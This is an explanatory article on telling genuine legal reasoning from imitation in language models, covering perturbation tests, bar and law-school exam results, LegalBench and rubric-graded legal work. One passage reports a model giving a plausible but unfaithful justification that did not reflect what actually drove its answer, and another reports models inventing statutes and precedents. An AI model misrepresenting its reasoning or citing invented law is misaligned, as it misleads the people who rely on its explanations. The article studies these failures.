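# Telling legal reasoning from imitation in language models: exam scores, graded work and formal models of legal argument

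## What legal reasoning is, and what imitating it would look like

Legal reasoning means using statutes, past court decisions and arguments about their meaning to get from the facts of a dispute to a conclusion about who should win. Lawyers do it to advise and persuade, and judges do it to justify their rulings. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write text that looks like the product of legal reasoning, and they score well on questions in the style of bar exams. People disagree about whether the models reach their answers by reasoning. The question matters to AI and Law, a research field that dates from the early 1980s, because its members have long tried to describe what lawyers do when they argue, precisely enough for a computer to follow.

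### A dispute over a recipe

In 1980 Tony Mason, who had a restaurant and lounge in Huntsville, Alabama, mixed Jack Daniel's whiskey, Triple Sec, sweet and sour mix and 7-Up. He named the drink Lynchburg Lemonade, and it came to make up about a third of his alcohol sales. Only his bartenders knew the recipe. They had orders not to reveal it, and they mixed the drink out of customers' sight. In February 1982 Winston Randle, a sales representative for the Jack Daniel distillery, learned the recipe at Mason's restaurant. Mason testified that he gave Randle part of it only because Randle promised him and his band a place in the advertising. About a year later the distillery was preparing a national promotion of the drink without Mason. He sued for about $13 million, and a jury awarded him one dollar. Both sides appealed, and the Alabama Court of Civil Appeals decided the case, *Mason v. Jack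 Daniel Distillery*, in 1987.

A lawyer would start by applying a rule. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and colleagues write the American rule on trade secrets as a short program in *Computational Models of Legal Argument*. The plaintiff wins if the information was a trade secret and the defendant misappropriated it. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable and its owner kept it secret. Misappropriation means using the information after wrongdoing, either a breach of confidence or an illegal act. Mason's sales show value, the orders to the bartenders show secrecy, and the promotion shows use. Randle's broken promise is at least an argument for wrongdoing.

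The phrase "kept it secret" needs interpretation. To interpret it, the court cited the only earlier decision in which an Alabama appellate court had considered what a trade secret is. In that case, the state's Supreme Court protected a company's engineering drawings and required only "a substantial element of secrecy". Under that standard, the bartenders' knowledge of the recipe did not hurt Mason's case.

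The distillery could reply that engineering drawings are hard to reproduce, whereas one witness testified that he could duplicate the drink after tasting it. Pointing out a difference that weakens the case for following a precedent is called distinguishing the precedent. Bench-Capon and colleagues explain that a fact missing from the new case is a distinction only if it favoured the side that won the old one. If it favoured the loser, its absence makes the new case stronger. The court answered the point about copying by citing other precedents in which judges had protected information that competitors could easily duplicate.

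Now imagine a second bar owner whose story matches Mason's in every respect, except that the salesman signed a nondisclosure agreement before he heard the recipe. If Mason had enough evidence to go to a jury, so does she, because the one difference helps her. This is an a fortiori argument. (Researchers call recurring facts that favour one side, such as a signed nondisclosure agreement, factors.)

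Finally, suppose that Randle had asked nobody and had worked out the recipe by tasting the drink. Trade-secret law does not protect against discovery by fair and honest means, and the US Supreme Court counted reverse engineering among those means in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp* (1974). The federal definition of "improper means" in the U.S. Code (2021) also expressly excludes it. Mason's claim would therefore fail, even though the recipe was valuable, he had guarded it and the distillery had used it. Legal conclusions are defeasible, meaning that they hold unless an exception or a stronger argument defeats them.

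### Precedent, holdings and IRAC

Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and England follow stare decisis, the doctrine that courts should stand by earlier decisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out, a person who doubts an earlier decision will usually reconsider it, but a court may have to follow one it believes was wrong. Lower courts must follow higher ones, and many appeal courts must follow their own past decisions unless they formally overrule them. Civil-law countries such as Finland have no such formal rule, though Linna and Linna (2025) note in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a consistent line of decisions from senior courts still carries great weight there.

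Only part of a judgment binds later courts. A judgment sets out the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning, the ruling on that issue, and the result. In Mason's case the result was further proceedings in the trial court. The ruling on the trade-secret point, or holding, was that his evidence was enough for a jury. One reason was that a secret can lie in the way someone combines familiar ingredients. Later courts must follow or distinguish the holding, but they need not adopt every reason behind it. They may ignore remarks that the decision did not depend on, which lawyers call dicta. In an unusually clear example, the judges in Mason wrote that the trial court may also have erred over the distillery's sales figures, "although we do not so hold".

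Courts seldom label their holdings clearly or fix the wording of the rule they apply, so later lawyers argue over how broad it is. They could read Mason's case as covering cocktails, recipes, or any new combination of known parts. Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2003) gives the example of a car accident, where the driver's speed may belong in the holding but the car's colour does not, and stresses that telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones takes practical judgment. AI and Law researchers have competing definitions of precedential constraint, the extent to which past decisions bind later courts.

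American law schools teach beginners to arrange all this under four headings: issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). Touro Law's *Learning to Work With IRAC* explains them.

- The issue is the legal question that the facts raise, here whether a recipe that several bartenders knew could be a trade secret.
- The rule is the governing law, with its definitions and exceptions.
- The application ties each part of the rule to a fact, usually with the word "because": Mason guarded the recipe, because his staff mixed the drink in the back and had orders to keep quiet.
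- The conclusion answers the question, and the writer then starts again with the next issue.

But IRAC is an outline, which is easy to copy. Touro Law warns students that using it will not make up for missing analysis. Linna and Linna use it only to organise their discussion, and observe that it has no step for establishing the facts. In *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?*, Prakken (2024) argues that the real legal work is in applying the rule, and that IRAC does not specify how to do this. He describes an experiment in which Trozze and colleagues told ChatGPT to use IRAC and counted its correct conclusions, but did not measure how well it had applied the method.

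### What "imitation" could mean

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from statistical regularities in an enormous body of writing, and it composes an answer by adding each predicted word and predicting again. Developers then train it further, for instance on human ratings and on problems whose answers they can check, and many recent models write out long working before they answer. The writing they learn from includes judgments, briefs and sample exam answers, so a paragraph with a rule, a citation and a "therefore" is a likely continuation of a legal question, whether or not anything in the computation amounted to weighing the cited case. Prakken illustrates how little the wording reveals with an example from December 2022, when ChatGPT described him as professor of AI and law at Utrecht University. The statement was fluent but false, and it became true nine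 months later. The same prose can be produced in several ways, and reasoning may be one of them, since predicting the last line of a sound argument may well require working the argument out.

Suppose an examiner asks a model whether a jury could find that Mason's recipe was a trade secret, and the model correctly answers yes and gives a good paragraph of reasons. The model could have reached that answer in at least three ways that most lawyers would not call reasoning.

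The model may have recalled a stored answer. The Mason opinion is online, and Prakken points out that some versions of the American bar exam are too, with their answers. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contain the test questions or answers. Contamination does not prove recall, since a model could still reason through a question it has seen, but it makes recall a plausible explanation. Contamination is also hard to check from outside, because the companies behind closed models do not disclose their training data. Researchers instead prompt a model to complete, date or reproduce a test item, as *From Small to Large* (2026) explains. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) kept the 81 German public-law exam cases in *GPBam* private. They also measured the longest run of words that each essay shared with its own reference solution and with the solutions to four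 other cases, and found no sign of memorised solutions.

Changing the facts of a case tests for recall more directly, because a memorized answer won't change with them. Mason served the drink in jars with a label advertising his lounge. If the label had also listed the ingredients, there would be no secret to protect. A model that still answers yes has probably matched the question to one in its training data.

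Or the model may have responded to surface cues, words that usually accompany an answer without being legal grounds for it. Prakken's example is a group of programs older than ChatGPT that predicted, from the text of judgments, whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. One early version was right 79% of the time. When Medvedeva and colleagues (2020) looked at which phrases best predicted a violation in such a system, the top three were "district prosecution office", "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant", none of which is a legal ground for finding one. In Mason's case the cue might be the phrase "secret formula", which came up when Mason's lawyers cross-examined Randle. To test for a cue, a tester can delete it and leave the legal grounds unchanged, or keep it and remove the grounds. If the answer depends on whether the phrase is present, the legal grounds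 were not producing it.

The last possibility is that the model's paragraph of reasons played no part in producing the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), whose work Prakken also discusses, showed GPT-3.5 a run of multiple-choice questions in which the right option was always A. GPT-3.5 then tended to pick A on the next question even where B was correct, and gave a substantive reason for A. A tester learns little about this from marking the answer, and more from seeing which changes to the prompt alter it. If changing the fact on which the explanation relies makes no difference, but changing something the explanation never mentions (such as the position of the earlier right answers) does, the explanation is not faithful. An unfaithful explanation can accompany a correct answer and can even be a good argument, but it does not describe how the model reached the answer. This is awkward in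 law, where judges have to justify their decisions.

### Editing the question

These observations come from perturbation tests, which edit a question and check whether the answer changes exactly when the law requires it to. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method for criminal law. Some of its edits preserve the correct answer, such as paraphrasing the case, changing the defendant's gender or adding an irrelevant expert opinion. Others alter it, such as turning intent into negligence, adding self-defence or changing the facts of a theft into those of a fraud. Let *x* be the original case, *τ(x)* the edited case and *f* the model. Then *f(τ(x))* should equal *f(x)* if the edit preserves the correct answer, and *y<sub>τ</sub>*, the correct answer to the edited case, if the edit changes that answer.

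A tester needs to check both that a model changes its answer when it should and that it keeps its answer when it should. On Chinese criminal cases, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 changed its answer 74% of the time when an edit called for a change, but kept its answer only 6% of the time when they added misleading material that didn't affect which law applied. A good part of the 74% may therefore reflect a readiness to change the answer after almost any edit. The 6% needs some care because the edits were designed to mislead and any difference in the list of statutes counted as a change. The 74% includes changes to wrong answers, so they also scored the correctness of the new statutes (0.69 out of 1).

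Simpler edits work on multiple-choice exams. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) replaces the correct option with "None of the provided options is correct", so a model that has only memorized the old option can no longer select it.

Deciding which edits are harmless takes legal knowledge. Renaming Mason's drink is safe, but moving his bar to another state may change the outcome, because the Alabama court let his claim go to a jury on a "scintilla" of evidence and a court elsewhere might ask for more.

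Any such test also needs ground truth, meaning the answer that the scorers treat as correct. Ground truth is relatively easy to get in tax law. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) used a set of tax cases for which people had already translated the statutes into a computer program. They altered figures in the cases by up to 30%, or altered figures in the rules, and ran the program again to get the new correct tax. Ground truth is much harder to get for essays. Zubaer and colleagues cite a study in which many markers graded the same law-exam answers, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. Even a decided case may supply only limited ground truth. The Mason decision settles that a jury could have found a trade secret, but not whether the recipe was one, because the appeal court never decided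 that.

How much a model's passing a test proves depends on whether the test looks for a necessary or a sufficient sign of reasoning. Any reasoner would show a necessary sign, so its absence counts against the model, while only a reasoner could show a sufficient sign, so its presence settles the matter. Giving the right answers across edits is close to necessary, though competent lawyers slip too. It is not sufficient, because the training data may have contained similar edits, or some shallow cue may happen to track them, as when every changed answer comes with a changed number. A high exam score is weaker evidence still, because a model can get one by recall without reasoning, and a model that reasons well can miss one because it does not know the law. Across 32 models, Zubaer and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.92 between essay scores and the ability to recite statutes word for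 word, though they do not claim that one causes the other. It is hard to think of any single behaviour that would be sufficient, so in practice testers look for a combination of results that no one shortcut would produce.

People who test language models for legal reasoning disagree about how to do it. Some rely on exams, because licensing bodies already use them to decide who may practise law. Others want experienced lawyers to grade finished work such as memos and draft contracts, because that is what clients pay for. Many researchers in AI and Law prefer to compute the right answers from an explicit model of legal argument, because a tester can then check each operation, such as distinguishing a precedent, as well as the final answer.

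## The case for exam scores

The argument for exams starts from their role in licensing lawyers. Roughly one candidate in five fails the American bar exam on the first attempt, after at least seven years of higher education and often an expensive preparation course. If a state treats a pass as evidence that a candidate can apply law to facts, a program's pass should also count as some evidence of that ability. In Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper*, the law professor Daniel Katz, who led the best-known study of this kind, calls the bar exam "an especially important test for AI to pass".

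He and his co-authors used the Uniform Bar Exam, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners writes and many states have adopted. It takes twelve hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points.

- The Multistate Bar Exam has 200 multiple-choice questions on seven subjects, from contracts to evidence. It carries 200 points.
- The essay exam has six half-hour questions, each with about a page of facts, and carries 120 points.
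- The performance test has two 90-minute assignments, such as a memo for a supervising lawyer, and carries 80 points.

This design saves a tester work. Each state publishes a pass mark, from 260 in Alabama to 273 in Arizona, so nobody has to invent a threshold for a model. Testers can also compare a model's score with human averages, such as about 68% on the multiple-choice part. State graders use a detailed rubric, and before they start, they mark 30 practice essays blind to check that their scores are consistent.

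A candidate can't pass the written parts by recitation alone, either. The essays describe new facts, and the performance test supplies its own statutes and cases, set in imaginary states. Its instructions warn that a familiar-looking case may differ from the one the candidate remembers. This resembles a perturbation test, since someone who answers from memory of the real case will sometimes be wrong.

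### GPT-4 takes the bar exam

OpenAI's early GPT models did no better than random guessing on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, got 49.2% of them right. A few months later, in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave a preliminary version of GPT-4 all three parts of the exam, and it got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right. It did best in contracts (88%) and worst in civil procedure (61%), which was also the worst subject for human candidates. They gave GPT-4's essays an average of 4.2 out of 6 and ChatGPT's an average of 3.0. Most states treat a 4 as a pass. GPT-4 scored 297 points in total, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam, while ChatGPT scored 213.

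The written answers are more interesting. One essay question was about expert testimony, which American federal courts admit only if it meets four requirements. ChatGPT left out one of them and discussed a different rule, while GPT-4 listed all four and applied them to the facts. Katz and colleagues expected the performance test to be harder for GPT-4, because it would have to ignore the real law in its training data. In one assignment, a man had moved to the imaginary state of Franklin and wanted his marriage annulled. GPT-4 correctly answered that the law of another state, Columbia, would probably govern, and that the Franklin court could annul the marriage but couldn't divide property outside the state. ChatGPT got both points wrong.

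GPT-4 also made mistakes, for example on the rule against perpetuities, a notoriously difficult part of property law, and on how to divide the assets of an invalid trust. Many human candidates lose marks on these topics.

There are some reasons to be cautious about the study. Two of its four authors worked at Casetext, a legal AI company. The team gave the models the essay questions one subquestion at a time and marked the answers themselves, although they also sent blinded samples to other lawyers, who gave marks as high or higher.

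### The top tenth of whom?

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it claimed that the model had scored in around the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam, and newspapers and law professors repeated the claim. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to trace the figure. The bar examiners don't publish percentiles, and the most likely source was a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, so Martínez recalculated the percentile against other groups.

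| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the average first-time score from official figures (287.6 out of 400), and worked out the spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate. For people who passed, Martínez dropped every total below 270 and, for each half of the exam, every score below 135. The second cut assumes that anyone weak on one half failed overall, which Martínez admits is implausible, so the striking 15 is rougher than it looks. (The abstract also gives 48 rather than 45 for the whole exam.)

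Martínez then ran the multiple-choice part 50 more times and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original score. The prompt mattered more than expected, and GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply told to answer the question and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. The essay marks are less reliable. Katz and colleagues graded the essays without a rubric or training as bar examiners, by comparing them with sample answers that Maryland had published as "good" but whose marks were unknown.

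GPT-4's pass looks much safer than its percentile. It scored 157 points on multiple choice, so to pass in Arizona, the strictest state, it needed 116 of the 200 points for writing. On Katz and colleagues' own conversion, that is an average of about 3.5 out of 6, and 3.1 would have been enough in Alabama. A proper bar examiner could have failed GPT-4 in Arizona, but only by taking about 0.7 of a mark off every answer.

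Drilling on old papers does not seem to be enough for every model to pass. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2025) reports training two of Meta's small models on up to 225 practice questions per subject. The better one, Llama 3 8B, rose from an average of 36% to about 53% after 20 questions per subject and then stopped improving, well short of the human average. Part of the gain came from learning to lay out its answers so that the marking software could read them. Drilling did not bring the small model up to GPT-4's level, though the experiment doesn't show whether it lacked legal knowledge or the ability to use it.

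### LegalBench

Even some people who like exam-style tests object that a single bar exam score shows little about which skills a model has. To address this, *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) collected small tasks, each testing one skill, from lawyers and legal scholars. Its 162 tasks come from 36 sources and fall into six kinds, four of which follow IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion).

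- **Issue-spotting** (17 tasks). Does a post on a legal advice forum raise a question about, say, welfare benefits?
- **Rule-recall** (5 tasks). What must a group of plaintiffs show before a federal court will let them sue as a class?
- **Rule-conclusion** (12 tasks). The prompt states the rule and the facts, and the model gives the outcome. In one example, Alice sells Bob her bike for $50, and the model must say whether the contract falls under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, or under the common law.
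- **Rule-application** (the same 12 tasks). The model must explain its answer, and people grade the explanation.
- **Interpretation** (118 tasks). Does this contract clause let one party audit the other?
- **Rhetorical understanding** (10 tasks). Does this sentence from a judgment define a term?

The grading of explanations bears most directly on reasoning. Graders check separately for errors and for analysis. "The contract is for a bike, so the Code governs it" contains no error, but it skips the key step, that a bike is movable and therefore a good. An explanation that restates the rule and the facts and then states the right result gets no credit for analysis.

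These are only a small part of the 162 tasks, however. Nearly three quarters are interpretation, mostly of contract clauses, and 112 call for a choice between two answers. Guha and colleagues acknowledge that they included only questions with one correct answer, which leaves out anything on which "reasonable minds may differ", and that the texts are short and mostly American. A model also does each step of IRAC on different facts, whereas a law student has to apply all four steps to the same facts.

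The scores have risen a long way. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a public leaderboard dated 13 October 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5 first at 88.56%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-3.5 scores 64.37% and GPT-4 Turbo 80.46%. But most of the rise came early. GPT-5, from 2025, scores 86.02%, and less than three points separate the first model from the twentieth.

The remaining 11% may not all be model error. In one example from Vals AI, a question asked where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer was Rule 4, which covers the notice that starts a lawsuit. Vals AI marked as incorrect an answer that named Rule 5 as the main source and mentioned Rule 4 for the summons and complaint, though a civil procedure teacher might have given it half marks.

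The leaderboard also hints at how much reasoning the tasks need. It lists some models twice, with and without long written working before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 82.06% with it and 82.95% without, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained less than two points from it. DeepSeek V3.2 gained ten. Still, for strong models, many of these tasks seem closer to recognising a type of clause than to working through an argument.

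### Law-school exams

Law-school exams are harder to mark but closer to what lawyers mean by legal reasoning. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 340 exams from 116 courses at the University of Zurich, with 7,537 questions in English and German on Swiss, European and international law. Of these, 2,841 are open questions, each with a model answer by a professor and guidance on the expected reasoning, such as which issue to spot and which rule to apply.

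Marking thousands of essays by hand for 35 models is impractical, so Fan and colleagues had three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B) mark each answer against the professor's and kept the lowest mark. To check this method, they had three Swiss-trained lawyers mark 50 answers. The lawyers' marks differed from one another by about two points out of ten on average. Fan and colleagues then compared each lawyer's marks, and the panel's, with the average of the other two lawyers' marks. The panel came closer than the lawyer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the lawyer. This is decent evidence that the automatic marks are usable, though the sample is small and lawyers who disagree this much are not a demanding standard.

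GPT-5 scored highest on the open questions, with 70.20 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.40, GPT-4o 56.93 and the smallest Llama 10. The test therefore separates the models, but it has no pass mark, and the university's rules kept students' marks out of the dataset, so a score of 70 is harder to interpret than 297 points on the bar exam.

In one subset of the multiple-choice half of *LEXam*, each question lists five legal statements, and the options are combinations of them, such as "only the first and fourth are correct". Fan and colleagues kept the statements the same and varied the number of options. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 69% with 4 options to 36% with 32, and the scores of all seven models they tested fell in the same way. They take this as a sign that the models guess and rely on spurious cues, and warn that ordinary multiple-choice tests overstate models' ability.

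Some of the fall is arithmetic. Five statements, each correct or incorrect, give 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations, so with 32 options the model has to judge all five correctly. If it judges each one correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the question right is *p*<sup>5</sup>. A score of 36% then means that *p* is about 0.81. With only 4 options, a model that is sure of two or three statements can often rule out the wrong answers. The same legal knowledge may produce both the 69% and the 36%, and neither is the "true" score.

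Unlike *LEXam*, the Maryland experiments compare a model's results with those of people. *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (TaxProf Blog, 2025) reports that seven law professors at the University of Maryland gave their spring 2025 final exams to OpenAI's o3 and graded its answers on the same curve as their students'. It got three A+s, an A, an A-, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4 Turbo's answers had ranged from a B+ to a D. The professors explained two of o3's weak grades. In administrative law, o3 did not know that the Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron*, a central case on when courts defer to government agencies, because that decision was not in its training data. In secured transactions, the professors had forgotten to give it a key part of the instructions.

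They repeated the exercise in spring 2026 with GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning-effort setting. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* lists the grades as two A+s, five grades in the A range and a B+. The professors read this as a possible plateau. GPT-5.5 did not noticeably beat o3, and it arguably did worse if one excuses the two grades that o3 lost for external reasons.

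This reading seems fair but weakly supported. Eight grades is very few, as the professors acknowledge, and the exams and the students on the curve were different each year. GPT-5.5's worst grade was also better than o3's worst. Most importantly, no grade is higher than an A+, so a model that already gets several has little room to improve. Other benchmarks provide better evidence for a plateau. Gemini 3 Pro scored 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on *LEXam*'s open questions, and GPT-5.2 is three points below GPT-5 on the LegalBench leaderboard.

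### Choosing an answer and writing one

Results on the multiple-choice and written parts of Japan's bar exam can differ widely. The multiple-choice part is worth 175 points, and candidates in 2024 needed 93 to pass, with at least 40% in each of constitutional, civil and criminal law. Questions are often grouped into blocks, and a candidate loses two points for one wrong answer in a block and all of the block's points for two. *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) describes how versions of GPT-4.1 passed this part with the help of a step in which the model checks its own answers.

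The results on the written part were very different. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) took 21 questions from the 2021 to 2023 papers, covering the seven compulsory subjects. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus each answered every question three times: with no help, with sample answers to other questions, and with both sample answers and the text of the relevant statutes. Seven experts from a Japanese law faculty, one for each subject, marked the 189 answers out of 100 on how well they handled the issues, the law, the facts and the structure of the argument.

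The average mark was 25.6, and in the real exam a mark below 25 is an automatic failure. The experts rated 162 of the answers "poor" and none "excellent". GPT-4o averaged about 17 and o3 about 30. The best result, 37.1, came from Claude 3 Opus, the oldest of the three models, when it was given both the sample answers and the statutes.

The experts' comments help to explain why. Sample answers cut complaints about bullet-point fragments from 28% of the commented answers to 6%. Supplying the statutes roughly halved complaints about missing or wrong provisions. But complaints that the answer did not really apply the law to the facts fell only from 36% with no help to 28% with all the help. The models also invented law. A law graduate who checked every citation found that 15% of the references to statutes and 67% of the references to precedents were false.

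These results are evidence against treating a multiple-choice score as a measure of legal reasoning in general, but they have limits. All three models are now old. A single expert marked each subject, so a harsh marker would lower every mark in that subject. Choi and colleagues also warn that they couldn't reproduce the official marking and that readers should be careful about comparing the marks with those of human candidates. Experts also sometimes prefer what models write. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, sixteen American professors wrote 40 contract-law questions and answers, then compared answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the models' answers about 75% of the time, and flagged 3.5% of them as harmful, against 12% of their colleagues' answers. However, a full exam script on Japanese civil procedure is much harder to write than these short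 explanations for students, which concerned law that is widely covered on the English-language internet.

### What defenders concede

Few people who use exams to test models claim that exams measure everything a lawyer does. Katz and colleagues write that many real tasks need more knowledge and ability than the bar exam tests, and Guha and colleagues built LegalBench partly because professional exams often don't resemble the work people want models to do. Prakken objects that exams test reasoning only indirectly, and past exam papers may be in a model's training data.

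Defenders also accept that a test stops being useful for comparing models once the best ones all do well on it. The LSAT, the American law-school admission test, requires no knowledge of law, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* documents the first model to get every question right. LegalBench is also close to no longer separating the best models. The usual response is to write harder exams, and this works for a while. When *LEXam*'s multiple-choice questions had 16 options each, the best models that Fan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, got just over half of them right.

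Even on a harder exam, a high score reflects both knowledge and reasoning. When o3 did badly in administrative law, it may have reasoned well from a case that was no longer good law. A tester can try to separate the two by changing what the model has to work with. In the LSAT study, removing the working that models write before they answer lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on the logical reasoning questions, while shuffling the answer choices made no meaningful difference. This suggests that writing out the working helps models answer correctly, at least on a test that doesn't require them to remember any law.

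The opposite approach is to supply the law and see what errors remain. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) describes a small open model for Japanese law that could look up statutes while answering, as could the models it was compared with. Two Japanese reasoning models in the comparison were better than XLaw at judging single true-or-false statements, but they scored only 92 and 82 on the multiple-choice part of the 2026 bar exam, below the pass mark. One of them reasoned at such length about questions with five statements that it gave no usable answer to 12% of the exam. The XLaw team concluded that reasoning held models back on the bar exam. On the patent attorney exam, their own model scored far below the pass mark, and there they could point to missing law, because the texts it searched left out the treaties covered by a sixth of the questions.

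## The case for grading finished legal work

Clients pay lawyers for briefs, memos and contracts, and judges owe the parties a written opinion. Some people think testers should give a language model this kind of work and judge whether the result is good enough to use, regardless of how the model produced it. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued for this view in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), when no program could yet write a passable brief.

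### Volokh's contest

Volokh argues that a hospital should use a program that diagnoses patients reliably, whether or not anyone would call it intelligent, and that a court should likewise accept a program as a judge if it reliably writes sound opinions. The program would have to explain its verdicts, because people would not trust a machine that gave no reasons. But he does not require it to reach its decisions as a human judge does. Whether the written reasons must be the ones that produced the decision is a separate dispute.

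To test whether the writing is good enough, he proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. In the contest for briefs, ten lawyers write ten each, and the program writes briefs on the same issues. Ten retired judges read them without knowing who wrote which, and say which persuade them most. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average lawyer, since most clients can't hire the best one. For opinions, the program competes against human judges of the rank it would replace, so a program meant for the Supreme Court has to match experienced appeal judges.

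Volokh thinks that a program that can write winning briefs is nearly able to serve as a judge. It could write an opinion for each possible outcome, compare them, and issue the one most likely to persuade. Human judges would review its drafts at first. If they almost never had to change anything, they could let it decide alone, much as a law firm promotes an associate to partner. He adds that this would require constitutional amendments and good protection against hacking.

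Volokh would evaluate a program acting as a judge by whether its opinions persuade experts. He chose this standard because experts disagree about which legal answers are correct, and a single expert may think several are defensible, but each can still say whether an opinion convinced them. Questions of fact, such as whether a witness lied, have true answers, so he would score the program's answers to them on test cases where the testers know the truth.

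The obvious worry is that a skilled writer can persuade people of a bad answer. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation, and that a panel which is persuaded has accepted the reasoning. This seems right about crude appeals to emotion, but a program that issues whichever opinion it can make most persuasive may decide the case by which side is easier to argue. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a good judge has to be open to argument without siding automatically with the better advocate. They took their test questions from appeal cases in which at least one judge had dissented, because a dissent shows that competent judges disagreed. Retired judges may well disagree on such questions too, so the panel's verdict could depend on who sits on it.

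*Judge AI* (2026) reports a related experiment, though it compares decisions rather than opinions. A language model decided the same cases as a group of human judges in earlier experiments, under nearly the same conditions, and followed the law more accurately than they did. In this respect it closely resembled a group of students who had also taken part, but few people would want those students as judges. Whether the model did better than the judges therefore depends on how strictly judges should apply the law, which legal scholars have long disputed.

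### Grading against a rubric

Volokh's contest takes up a lot of retired judges' time, and somebody would have to repeat it for every new model. Since 2025 legal benchmarks have converged on a method that takes less of experts' time, according to Nagl's (2026) research review in *SoK*. An expert writes a rubric for each task, listing what a good answer must contain, and a language model checks each answer against it.

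The largest example is the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells legal AI. The benchmark has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 grading criteria, or about 60 per task. In each task, according to *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), the model gets an instruction of about fifty words, written as a partner would write to a junior lawyer, and a folder of client documents, some of them irrelevant. It must produce a document that the partner could review.

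In one task, a buyer plans to acquire a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, for $458 million. Some of Crestview's contracts have clauses that alter their terms if the company changes hands. The model must find these clauses among eight major contracts and other papers, assess the risk to the deal, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric covers nine legal issues with 57 pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether the memo notes that one licence stops being exclusive after a sale, or whether it adds up the total financial exposure.

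A tester can score the passes and fails in two ways. Partial credit is the share of criteria the document meets. Under the all-criteria rule, which Harvey uses, a task passes only if the document meets every criterion.

The two can differ widely for the same work. If a model misses ten of the 200 criteria in a set of ten tasks with 20 criteria each, it has met 95% of them. It passes nine of the ten tasks if all the misses fall in one task, but none if one miss falls in each. Longer rubrics make it harder to meet every criterion. If a model meets each criterion with probability 0.95, and its misses are independent, it will meet all 57 in the Crestview task with probability 0.95<sup>57</sup>, or about 5%. At 0.99 per criterion, the probability is 56%.

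Harvey defends the strict rule by arguing that a memo that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could surface after the deal closes. This is a good argument for requiring all nine issues but a weaker one for requiring all 57 criteria, since Harvey's rubrics also cover severity ratings and formatting choices, some of which a partner could fix in a minute. Volokh would call a model good enough once it matched the average lawyer. Harvey's announcements don't include a pass rate for human associates, so these scores can't show whether a model meets that standard.

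### Results on Harvey's benchmark

Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (26 May 2026) reports low pass rates on a private set of tasks: 7.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 2.1% for GPT-5.5 and 0.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Opus 4.7 cost about $51 and took 22 minutes per task. Runs in which a model checked and revised its draft scored 1.5 points higher on average, a large gain when the best score is 7.1%. Different models led in different practice areas, and Harvey concluded that firms will need several models. Harvey sells legal AI to firms, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

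Two independent testing companies have since run newer models on 120 private tasks. The table gives some results from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (19 November 2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, as it stood in early December.

| Tester | Model | Criteria met | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Vals AI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% |
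| Artificial Analysis | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% |
| Artificial Analysis | GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 15.0% |
| Artificial Analysis | Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 8.9% |

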